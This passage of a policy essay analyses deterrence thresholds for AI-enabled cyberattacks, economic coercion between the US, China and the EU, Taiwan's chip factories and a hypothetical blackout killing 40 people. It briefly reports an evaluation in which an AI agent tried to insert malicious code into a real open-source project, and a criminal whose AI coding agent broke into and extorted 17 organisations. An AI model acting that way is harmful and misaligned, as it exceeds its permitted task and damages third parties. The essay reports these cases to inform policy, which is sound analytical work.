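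The danger of constant cyber activity may depend on the circumstances. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calmer times by giving leaders an alternative to a missile strike, but can make a crisis worse when war looks close. In the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, Fischerkeller himself points out that two nuclear-armed equals have never used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, and that academic research gives no reason to be confident that such operations would calm one.

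### What AI adds to the attacker

Britain's AI Security Institute produces the best public measurements of what AI can do in a cyberattack. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the newest models were ahead of the trend since 2024 on cyber tasks.

The institute's own tests have also gone wrong. In one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. If many organisations had installed the altered software, a test of one system might have become an attack on all of them that no government had ordered.

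AI also lets people with little skill attack far more targets. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical ability who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month in 2025. The agent scanned for weaknesses, broke in, stole the data and wrote the ransom notes. A few years earlier, investigators could have taken a campaign like that as a sign of an organised group or a state, but they now have less reason to.

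In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could turn cyberattacks into strategic weapons comparable to bombing. They start from Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. For instance, an attacker who tries to do a lot of damage quickly is likely to lose control of the effects. Bahrami and colleagues think this trade-off exists because a human team can manage only so much at once. An AI could watch thousands of footholds in a rival's networks, replace the ones that defenders close, and choose targets precisely while working fast.

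One proposal is to compare how fast an attacker can break things with how fast the victim can repair them. Suppose attackers disable 20 hospital systems a day and technicians restore 15. Each outage is temporary, but the backlog grows by five a day, and after two months 300 systems are down. If the technicians could restore 25 a day, no backlog would build up. This comparison is useful for assessing "reversible" damage, which the scale-and-effects test tends to undervalue.

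The evidence that AI has already changed the balance is weaker. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that there is no complete public example of a strategic AI-enabled campaign. Their main case is a series of attacks on Iran that they attribute to Israel, including one that disabled about 80 per cent of Iran's petrol stations in 2021 and another that disabled about 70 per cent in 2023. The 2021 attack came before capable AI agents existed, so it mostly shows what skilled people could do without them. Bahrami also works for a company that builds offensive AI agents, and Chang for one that sells security products. Both companies would benefit if readers believed their argument, though this doesn't make it wrong.

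### What AI adds to the defender

Defenders can use the same kind of software. In the final of an American government competition in 2025, AI systems found 86 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, and correctly patched 68 per cent. Bahrami and colleagues describe another case, in which Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw that criminals were about to exploit, and the fix was ready within 48 hours.

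Bahrami and colleagues still expect attackers to have the advantage for now. An attacker needs one way in, while a defender has to watch them all. If a hospital had 500 flaws and patched 68 per cent, 160 would remain. Attackers can also use a new model the day they get it, whereas a hospital has to buy it, check that it complies with the rules on patient data and make it work with old equipment. I would expect this delay to matter more than the quality of the models, and governments could shorten it by paying for the software and the staff to install it. --

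## When economic harm justifies a response

An attack on a bank or a stock exchange may cost people far more money than an attack on a hospital, which can hurt people directly, without injuring anyone or breaking any machines. Governments disagree about whether such a financial attack could ever justify a military response. Governments also threaten each other with economic harm. The United States and China can each badly damage the other's economy, which looks at first like a milder form of mutual assured destruction.

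### A crashed stock exchange

The Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree on whether a cyberattack on a major international stock exchange that makes the market crash would be an armed attack. Some thought financial loss alone was not the kind of damage that could justify self-defence. Others thought a crash could be catastrophic enough to count even without physical damage. The experts acted in a personal capacity, as the introduction to *Tallinn Manual 2.0* makes clear, so the positions governments have taken since matter more.

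In 2019 France said that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it did considerable economic damage. The Netherlands was more cautious that year. It did not rule out treating an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact as a use of force, which is a lower threshold than an armed attack. It also noted that countries had not agreed on whether an attack without deaths or physical damage could be an armed attack. The Dutch defence minister had gone further in 2018, saying that an attack on the country's entire financial system would be one.

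Later statements tend to support the same view but don't settle the question. Norway said in 2021 that sabotaging a country's banking system could be a use of force. Singapore said that a long outage of its critical infrastructure might be an armed attack even without physical damage. Finland thought the case of a collapsed financial system needed more study, and none of the three countries gave a figure for how much harm would be enough.

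The scale-and-effects test is hard to apply to a cyberattack that crashes a market, because the test compares cyberattacks with non-cyber acts, and two very different kinds of act can cause a crash. If a state bombed the exchange, everyone would call it an armed attack. But a state can also cause a crash by selling another country's bonds or refusing to trade with it, and the law doesn't treat that as force. When governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945, they rejected a Brazilian proposal to ban economic measures along with force. American pressure on the pound helped to drive Britain out of Suez in 1956, but Britain could hardly have claimed a right to defend itself against the United States.

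France's position needs a condition beyond the size of the loss, that the attacker broke into the victim's systems. Without it, the harshest sanctions would count as armed attacks, which few governments would accept. With it, the position is reasonable for an attack that leaves people unable to buy food or medicine for weeks, because such an attack would eventually kill people, but much less convincing for one that makes share prices fall.

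Share prices can fall sharply without serious economic harm. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion in value, or 0.8 per cent of a year's GDP, and recovered within minutes. AI makes this kind of hoax easier because it can produce convincing pictures and voices to support the false report.

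### Putting numbers on the threshold

A government could try to avoid such mistakes by measuring several things at once. For example, a country with 20 million people and an annual GDP of €1,000 billion could announce that it may treat an event as an armed attack if the event costs at least 1 per cent of GDP, lasts at least seven days and leaves at least 5 million people unable to make or receive payments. The figures below are invented.

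| Event | Loss, share of GDP | Duration | People without payments | Over the threshold? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hoax crashes share prices | 5% on paper | 10 minutes | None | No | Rightly left out |
| A rival's AI agents shut down all electronic payments | 1% | 6 days | 20 million | No | Wrongly missed |
| A rival's AI agents destroy pension records | 0.3% | 60 days | 2 million | No | Wrongly missed |
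| A rival bars the country's banks from its payment network | 1.5% | 30 days | 6 million | Yes | Wrongly included |
| The country's own banks install a faulty update | 1.1% | 10 days | 12 million | Yes | Wrongly included |

The threshold wrongly includes two events, the sanctions and the faulty update. The government can exclude both fairly easily by adding a requirement that a state ordered a break-in. It would then have to work out whether anyone gave such an order, which could take longer than the outage.

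Attacks that the threshold misses are a harder problem. A rival who had read the announcement could shut down every payment in the country and stop after six days. The government could close this gap by multiplying people by days, which would turn 5 million people for seven days into a threshold of 35 million person-days. The six-day attack, at 120 million, would then exceed it. The attack on pensions also comes to 120 million person-days, but it still fails the test of 1 per cent of GDP. Dropping that test would catch it, but would also catch an attack that left 100,000 people without payments for a year, which is a poor reason to start a war even though those people would suffer badly.

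The GDP test is also too slow. Statisticians need weeks or months to estimate lost output, whereas banks can count failed payments the same day. A count of failed payments would therefore be a sensible trigger for emergency cash, talks with allies and demands for an explanation. It would be less suitable as a trigger for force, because the public seems to support force mainly after an attack has killed someone.

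### The European Union's written threshold

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*, better known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, sets a threshold for when the EU can respond to economic harm with tariffs and other trade restrictions. It has been in force since 27 December 2023. It defines economic coercion as a foreign country applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state do something, or stop doing it, and so interfering in their "legitimate sovereign choices".

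This definition depends on the aim as well as the damage. Banning European beef until a member state changes its policy on Taiwan is probably coercion, but banning it because it is contaminated is not. The regulation sets no minimum amount of damage, so officials have to weigh how severe, broad and lasting the measure is, whether it belongs to a pattern, and whether the foreign country has a legitimate concern that it first tried to settle in good faith.

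| Step | Who decides | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | European Commission | 4 months |
| Declare that it is coercion | Council of member states, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Negotiate, and assess whether to respond | European Commission | 6 months |
| Adopt a response | European Commission, unless a committee of member states fails to back it | None |
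| Put the response into effect | European Commission | 3 months |

If every step took its normal maximum time, the response would begin more than 15 months after the examination began. In urgent cases, the Commission can skip the final warning but not the Council's vote.

The EU's possible responses to economic coercion include tariffs, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment, banking and intellectual property. These responses may not exceed the injury to the EU. This cap is fair, but it limits deterrence. Suppose a country does €5 billion of damage to win a concession that it values at €8 billion. Even if the EU were certain to respond, a response that cost the country €5 billion would leave the coercion profitable.

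The instrument gives more assurance than most threats do. If the foreign country suspends its coercion, the Commission must suspend the response, so that country can rely on a legal rule as well as a politician's word.

Some AI-related threats would fit the definition well, such as a threat to cut European companies off from advanced chips or AI models unless the EU repealed a law. A cyberattack on a stock exchange with no demand attached would not fit, nor would damage by an AI agent acting without orders, because in both cases nobody is trying to change a European decision.

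As of November 2026 the EU had never used the instrument, according to denar.mk's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, a Macedonian report based on Politico. In January the European Parliament called for its use after President Trump threatened to annex Greenland, a Danish territory. The Commission chose to negotiate, and Trump later softened his threats. The possibility of European retaliation may have helped, but this sequence of events doesn't prove it.

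Part of the reluctance comes from how few countries each episode of coercion has affected. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, by the European trade research group GTPO, counts 27 public episodes against member states since 2016, the broadest of which affected seven. The Council needs the support of 15 countries representing 65 per cent of the EU's population to act, so even in that case at least eight unaffected countries would have had to risk Chinese or American retaliation to help the others. Many of the episodes came before the instrument existed, so the count can't show that the instrument failed to deter coercion.

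That study, by Lukas Schaupp, proposes published indicators that would oblige the Commission to open an examination, and would let the Commission declare coercion without the Council. Member states would still control the response. A numerical threshold works well for opening an examination, because a mistaken examination does little harm. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) argues that the real obstacle is a lack of political will. Easier voting rules would reduce how much will is needed, but somebody would still have to accept the retaliation.

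France and Germany have asked for a faster trade tool, which they called a "second strike" tool. Under their plan, the Commission could act unless a qualified majority of member states stopped it. Brussels has been looking for a less nuclear-sounding name and has tentatively settled on "ReadyEU", according to Global Times' *EU reportedly nears new trade tool to restrict market access*.

The nuclear name was apt because Wohlstetter's hurdles for nuclear deterrence also apply to Europe's economic retaliation. China could not destroy the European market with a first strike, so Europe would still be able to retaliate. Its weakness is at the third hurdle, deciding to retaliate.

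The Commission was due to present its proposal on 9 December. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) explains that the Commission expects to be able to restrict imports before finishing its investigation. That makes a mistaken response more likely, much as launching missiles on the first warning would, but a government can apologise for a tariff and remove it. China has already threatened to retaliate, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026).

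### Chips against rare earths

The United States and China have imposed trade restrictions on each other without waiting for such procedures. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its controls on chip technology, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs with export controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and missiles. The same month, the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. In July it agreed to allow the sales again, and American officials linked the change to a deal over rare earths.

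The two governments repeated the exchange that autumn. Washington extended its export controls to subsidiaries of companies it had blacklisted, and in October Beijing widened its rare-earth controls. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi then met in South Korea, and both sides suspended their newest measures for a year.

In November 2026 China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States then tightened the rules on China's use of advanced AI chips in overseas datacentres. Beijing said this broke the leaders' understanding and warned of countermeasures, but still extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban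 to maintain truce* (2026).

This record is not much like MAD, because each government carried out its threats several times and the other responded. China's controls succeeded as compellence in 2025, when they helped to make Washington back down, but they did not deter the new chip rules a year later. The two sides have something closer to a truce, reached after each learned from these exchanges how much damage the other could do.

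### How economic threats differ from nuclear ones

Economic weapons are slower than missiles, which arrive in half an hour. An export ban starts to hurt only when factories use up their stocks. Ford stopped a Chicago car plant in May 2025 for lack of magnets, several weeks after the April controls. Chip controls take longer still, because the chips already in China keep working. These delays leave time to negotiate before the worst damage. AI may provide a faster weapon, because a company that sells access to a model over the internet could cut off a whole country in minutes.

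Economic measures are also easier to reverse, which makes a threat to use them more believable, because a leader can undo most of a mistake. A promise to stop using them is less believable for the same reason. China's pauses in its mineral export bans can end on a fixed date, and its general licensing rules and its ban on exports to American military users remain in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). An American manufacturer that gets gallium this month doesn't know whether it will get any in February.

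A state that bans exports suffers at once because its own companies lose sales, whereas a nuclear attacker suffers when the enemy retaliates. Governments therefore look for measures that hurt the other side more. Gallium is close to ideal for China, which makes 99 per cent of the world's primary supply but earns little from it, while a chip factory without it may have to stop. Export controls on chips cost the United States more, because China is a large market for Nvidia. The EU made the same calculation in 2018 when it answered American steel tariffs with duties on Kentucky bourbon and Harley-Davidson motorcycles. Cecilia Malmström, then its trade commissioner, recalls in IEP Bocconi's *Trade and Economic Coercion* that the duties sent a political signal at little cost to European consumers.

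Countries outside the dispute suffer too. China's April 2025 licensing rules for rare earths covered exports to every country, so European companies also had trouble getting them. In October 2026 the EU was still negotiating with Beijing over licences, and Steptoe's *EU Momentum For Economic Security Tools Grows* (2026) lists progress on them among the results of that month's trade talks. The new American chip rules may likewise take business from countries that host datacentres for Chinese customers. A country harmed in this way may respond by pressing for a settlement or by joining the other side.

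Economic threats weaken over time, and this is the difference from nuclear threats that matters most for stability. A well-maintained missile is as frightening after ten years, but a customer threatened with a cutoff starts looking for another supplier. Suppose that cutting off a mineral would cost a rival 100 today, and that each year the rival replaces a fifth of its remaining dependence. The threatened loss falls to 80 after one year, 51 after three and 41 after four. If deterring the rival takes a threatened loss of 50, the threat stops working in the fourth year. The country making the threat may be tempted to carry it out before then, just as a country with vulnerable bombers might be tempted in a nuclear crisis to use them before they were destroyed.

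Replacement can be much slower than that, as China's share of gallium shows. Neither side can measure its dependence as easily as the superpowers counted launchers. Carlo Altomonte, an economist at Bocconi University in Milan, can see from trade data what a company imports and from which country, but often not which firm supplied it. A whole industry may rely on one factory without anyone in government knowing. A state could therefore do far more damage than it intended, or find that a threat it thought was powerful has little effect.

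### Saving a threat for AI misuse

The chip and mineral controls grew out of a contest over trade and technology, and neither side offered to lift them if the other stopped using AI for cyberattacks. This limits how well they can deter AI misuse, since a country that expects to be punished either way has little reason to hold back.

Suppose that losing access to chips would do China 100 units of harm, and that China sees an 80 per cent chance of losing access if it orders a damaging AI-enabled attack and a 70 per cent chance if it doesn't. Attacking then adds only 10 units of expected harm, so the threat would not deter an attack worth 15 units to China. If China thought restraint would cut the risk to 20 per cent, attacking would add 60 units of expected harm.

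The United States would find it hard to promise to lift its chip restrictions if China stopped hacking, because it imposes them partly to slow China's military use of AI. A government that wants to deter misuse should therefore keep some other penalty in reserve, such as closing its market to companies that helped with an attack. It should say in advance what would trigger the penalty and what would end it. The EU's duty to suspend its response when coercion stops is a useful model for deciding when to end the penalty.

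Such a penalty could deter a trading state that is considering a disruptive attack and expects investigators to identify it. It would do little to deter a government that thinks it is about to gain lasting dominance through AI, especially one that expects its AI to find substitutes for whatever its rivals refuse to sell.

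## Geopolitical thresholds and responses that cross domains

A geopolitical threshold is a change in a state's position in the world that would make it act even if nobody had attacked its territory, people or computers, or restricted its trade. The change might be a shift in power towards a rival, a broken promise between allies, or the seizure of a supplier that the state can't replace.

China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 sets a legal threshold for using "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan. It allows them if Taiwan secedes, if a major incident would bring secession about, or if the chances of peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted". None of these conditions requires an armed attack. The American threshold is vaguer. The Pentagon's Elbridge Colby said in December 2026 that Washington was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" but did "insist on a favorable balance of power in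 the Indo-Pacific", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). His statement combines a threat with an assurance, but China cannot tell from it how much better its AI could become before Washington considered the balance unfavourable.

### Acting before anyone attacks

Fear of a shift in power can lead to war even if the shift never happens. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. He thinks a fast race makes this more dangerous, because companies and governments cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would give everyone the same expectations. That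 openness is doubtful, since racing governments have good reasons to hide their progress.

International law gives a government that fears an attack little room to use force. The UN Charter's right of self-defence applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept pre-emption, which means using force against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the American statesman Daniel Webster. In his complaint about Britain's destruction of the steamer *Caroline* in American waters in 1837, he wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming". Prevention means using force earlier, against a danger that is only predicted. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 on the grounds that it would eventually produce nuclear weapons, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

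The law treats prevention differently mainly because other states can usually check whether an attack has happened, but can't check what a rival would have done in ten years. Suppose ten rising powers frighten a state over a century, and two of them would eventually have attacked it. A policy of preventive war would start ten wars to avoid two. Any other state could use the same excuse. A UN panel considering preventive force in 2004 concluded that "allowing one to so act is to allow all", and said such cases should go to the Security Council. This is a weak remedy when the suspect has a veto, as China, Russia and the United States do.

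Building a powerful AI does not by itself break international law either. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice said that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. The sabotage of AI projects that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect would therefore be hard to justify as self-defence. A shift in power is a bad threshold for an attack, but a state that fears being overtaken may still reasonably spend more on its own AI, form alliances or, subject to its trade agreements, refuse to sell chips.

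### Taiwan's chip factories

TSMC, the main maker of advanced processors, has most of its factories in Taiwan. If China took or blockaded the island, American AI companies would lose their main source of new chips without anybody attacking the United States.

The United States has never said exactly what it would do if China moved against Taiwan. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, it regards any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a matter of "grave concern", but the Act doesn't oblige it to fight. If China invaded and Taiwan asked for help, the United States would probably invoke collective self-defence, though Taiwan's disputed statehood would complicate the argument. Losing access to Taiwan's chips would not give the United States a right to use force, because losing a supplier is an economic injury.

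Washington could announce that it would respond the first time Chinese officers boarded a ship bound for Taiwan without its consent. This would be a better threshold than a month in which Taiwan's exports of advanced chips fell by half, because everyone could recognise a boarding, while an earthquake could also cause exports to fall. China could also stay below the export threshold by beginning with "customs inspections" that delayed only a few ships. But it might be hard to persuade Americans that one boarding was worth a war with a nuclear power, so the announced response would have to be something smaller, such as naval escorts.

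In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed a form of denial in which Taiwan would threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded, so that China would not gain them. The threat would deter China only to the extent that China wants the factories. If taking Taiwan were worth 100 to China's leaders and the factories accounted for 15 of that, destroying them would still leave 85. China claimed the island long before TSMC existed, so the factories' share may be even smaller. Carrying out the threat would also ruin Taiwan's economy and deprive its allies of the chips they were trying to protect.

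Reassuring an adversary can also unsettle partners. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, China's account quoted President Trump as saying that the United States does "not support" Taiwan's independence, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. If Xi believed him, he would have less reason to fear that Taiwan would soon secede. But the same words might make people in Taiwan and Japan wonder how much American help they could expect.

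A smaller dispute shows how two governments can each believe that the other has seized a critical supplier. In 2025 the Netherlands intervened in Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech since 2019, and a court took away Wingtech's control of the management. The Dutch government said it was keeping essential technology available, but Beijing saw a foreign state taking over a Chinese company. China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in Chinese factories, and carmakers outside the dispute ran short. The dispute has continued into late 2026. A Dutch court let the managers it had appointed look for outside investors, and Wingtech promised to appeal, according to the Egyptian site elbalad.news.

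### An ally that runs on another state's AI

An American ally might use an American model, hosted in a datacentre in Virginia, to dispatch its ambulances, run its tax office and plan its air defence. The ally could lose access to it in several ways.

If a rival destroyed the datacentre, the United States would be the victim of the attack, even if most of the deaths occurred in the ally's ambulances. The ally would have a strong interest in the response but little control over it.

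NATO's treaty commits members to help each other after an armed attack, but it doesn't cover the American government or the company cutting off an ally's access to AI. A cutoff during a crisis would still look like betrayal to the ally, which would probably start buying from another supplier or building its own AI. The two countries could avoid some of this by agreeing on a notice period of, say, a year, and by keeping a working copy of the model on the ally's territory. The company would then have to trust the ally to protect the copy from theft.

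The ally might also switch to Chinese AI, and Washington might treat that as crossing another threshold. In 2019, American officials similarly warned Germany that they might share less intelligence if Germany let the Chinese company Huawei build its 5G network. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei's equipment from its own 5G network, partly because American sanctions had made the company's supplies less reliable.

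Governments often say they must defend one ally so that the others keep trusting them. Political scientists disagree about whether they are right. Daryl Press studied crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War, and argued in 2005 that leaders judge a threat by the other side's current power and interests and pay little attention to whether it kept its word before. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. An ally's dependence on American AI gives the United States a current interest in protecting it, which on Press's theory should make an American promise to defend that ally more believable.

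### Answering in a different domain

The warning to Germany used intelligence sharing to influence a decision about telephone equipment. Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke's 2019 book *Cross-Domain Deterrence* defines its title term as the use of threats of one kind, or a mixture of kinds, to dissuade an opponent from an act of another kind that would change the status quo. A domain can be any distinct means of influence, including trade and diplomacy as well as land, sea and cyberspace. The practice is older than the term; in 1962 the United States used ships to deal with missiles on land in Cuba.

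A state may cross domains because it can't respond in kind. A country with no useful access to its attacker's networks can still close its market to the attacker's companies. A state may also cross domains to respond less violently. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes that he had been told might kill 150 people. He said the strikes were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". American forces reportedly attacked Iranian computers instead.

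Trump was comparing deaths with the loss of a machine, which seems to be what proportionality ordinarily means. The legal tests are slightly different. Force used in self-defence must be proportionate to what the victim needs to do to end the attack, so it may cause more harm than the attack did, or may have to cause less. Countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury.

The International Court of Justice applied the first rule to the United States in its *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003. In April 1988 a mine in the Persian Gulf badly damaged an American warship but did not sink it or kill anyone. The United States responded by destroying Iranian oil platforms as part of a larger operation. The court found this response disproportionate. It also found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

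Judges can compare ships with platforms, but governments have no agreed rate for converting deaths into lost exports. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, 40 deaths would equal $520 million in lost exports. A government that announced sanctions of exactly that amount would insult the families and tell the attacker what it costs to kill 40 people. The attacker's government might also use a very different figure.

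Each side is also likely to judge its own reply as milder than the other side does. Suppose both countries count harm they suffer at full value and harm they cause at half, and each intends only to match what the other did. If the first does 10 units of harm, the second will do 20, the first will then do 40, and the second will do 80.

Such differences already appear in the trade dispute. In Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*, China's commerce ministry calls the country's new regulations "defensive in nature" and describes American limits on remote access to computing as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. American officials say those limits protect national security.

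Automated defences could make this happen faster. Jiang, the Fudan University scholar, warns that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity by itself, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone had worked out what happened, according to The Straits Times. Responding in a different domain tends to slow the exchange, since a government has to meet and sign something before it imposes a tariff. But a change of domain can also cross a firebreak. Officials may consider bombing an empty server building a restrained answer to a cyberattack that killed people, while the other side sees it as the start of a war.

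### A blackout with 40 deaths

Suppose that AI agents shut down the power grid of a country in both NATO and the EU for three days. Ten million people cannot make payments, and 40 people die, some because their home ventilators stop working. Investigators are 70 per cent confident that the agents came from a laboratory in a nuclear-armed rival country, and the laboratory does some work for that country's government. The investigators have no proof that anyone ordered the attack, and nobody has made a demand.

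The table compares what the different thresholds would advise the United States and the ally to do.

| Threshold | Has the blackout crossed it? | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No. The loss is far too small for the "extreme circumstances" in American policy, and the agents left nuclear command systems alone | Make no nuclear threat, and check that warning systems still work |
| Cyber | The harm probably amounts to an armed attack, but only if a state was responsible | Block the agents now. Use force only if a state was behind them and more attacks are coming |
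| Economic | No. The EU's instrument requires an attempt to change a European decision, and three days is less than the seven in the earlier invented threshold | Provide emergency cash, and prepare sanctions on the people responsible |
| Geopolitical | Yes, for the alliance commitment. Power has not shifted, and nobody has seized a supplier | Help the ally visibly and at once, whoever did it |

The person-day rule gives the same economic answer. Ten million people without payments for three days is 30 million person-days, just short of the 35 million threshold in the previous section. If two more hospitals were affected or the power stayed off for another day, the same party would still be responsible, but the extra day would take the blackout over that threshold.

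The most serious conflict is between the cyber and geopolitical answers. Alliance politics requires a fast response, but the evidence required by law may take weeks to collect. The two governments can avoid much of this conflict by sending generators, engineers and investigators, because none of that depends on knowing who was to blame. Sending bombers would reassure the ally too, but the rival might think an attack was coming. The United States also couldn't decide on its own that its ally was under armed attack. The ally would have to say so and ask for help, according to the same 1986 judgment.

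The nuclear and cyber answers conflict less than they seem to, because the United States can decline to make a nuclear threat and still respond in other ways. But an official trying to sound firm might say "all options are on the table", which the rival could read as a nuclear threat in response to 40 deaths.

If Shandler and colleagues are right about a lethality threshold, the deaths would increase public support for using force. But the 70 per cent confidence applies only to where the agents came from. Suppose that, if they did come from that laboratory, there is an even chance that the rival's government ordered the attack. The overall chance that it gave the order is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent, so it probably did not.

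The next table shows how confident a government should be that the rival ordered the attack before it chooses each reply. The values are invented.

| Reply | Value if the rival ordered the attack | Value if it did not | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand the laboratory's records | +5 | −1 | 17% |
| Sanction the rival's government | +15 | −10 | 40% |
| Bomb the laboratory | +40 | −60 | 60% |

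At 35 per cent, only the demand for records is worth making. An official who forgot the second question and used 70 per cent would think all three replies were justified, including the bombing. This is probably the easiest mistake to make after such an attack, because investigators report where the attack came from, and a minister can mistake that for a finding about who did it. In *Oil Platforms*, even "highly suggestive" evidence did not justify the use of force.

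The appropriate response could depend on what the records show. If they showed that the rival ordered the blackout, the ally could treat it as an armed attack and, if more attacks were coming, use force to prevent them. If they showed an accident, the rival would owe compensation, at least if it had known of the danger and ignored it. If the rival refused to hand them over, that should raise suspicion but wouldn't prove guilt, because an innocent government might also want to hide an unreleased model. Sanctions would then be a reasonable next step. The EU can already sanction people and organisations responsible for serious cyberattacks, though all its member states have to agree.

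Some of the other rules discussed earlier add little. AI companies' capability thresholds don't help decide who was responsible, and governments have not adopted Sisson's rule that only humans should start such attacks.

### How Washington and Beijing would talk about it

If the rival were China, the United States would want to ask for the records quickly. During Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, which would provide a way to do this, and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

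The agreement leaves out most of what an official would need in a crisis. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. In the blackout case, the country with 40 dead would have to rely on the Americans to ask its questions, because the channel connects only Washington and Beijing.

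So far economic officials have led the talks. The first AI dialogue was part of that month's trade consultations between the two countries, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, and the next round was set for 27 November, as Taiwan's United Daily News reported. No public account seems to confirm that the second round happened. Economic officials may be good at agreeing on how to test new models, which Bessent wanted to discuss, but they don't command the people who would decide whether the blackout was an attack.

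The American and Chinese armed forces held their own talks, on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on safety at sea in Shanghai later that month. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Korea Times reports that a separate memorandum on preventing military accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to Sky News Arabia.

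Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published by War on the Rocks in November, warns against expecting the September agreement to deliver arms control. The agreement does not limit either country's AI or change the balance of power, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. She thinks it is better understood as a voluntary confidence-building measure, which could reduce tension and the risk that an accident leads to an unwanted conflict. She looks to the Cold War for guidance, but expects today's rivalry and the nature of AI to bring new difficulties and opportunities.

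Lonergan's modest standard seems right, and a Cold War agreement shows what the channel could still become. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war, and about any signs of interference with their warning systems. The side whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. An AI version could require a government to report an agent that had escaped into the other country's networks, shut it down and keep its records. This would give the two countries an agreed definition of "incident" without requiring either to give up a lead in AI.

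A duty to report would help only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, Chinese officials declined to take American calls on the existing military line. The Straits Times reports the China specialist Carla Freeman's explanation that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. After a blackout that killed 40 people, Americans could easily take several days of silence as an admission of guilt.
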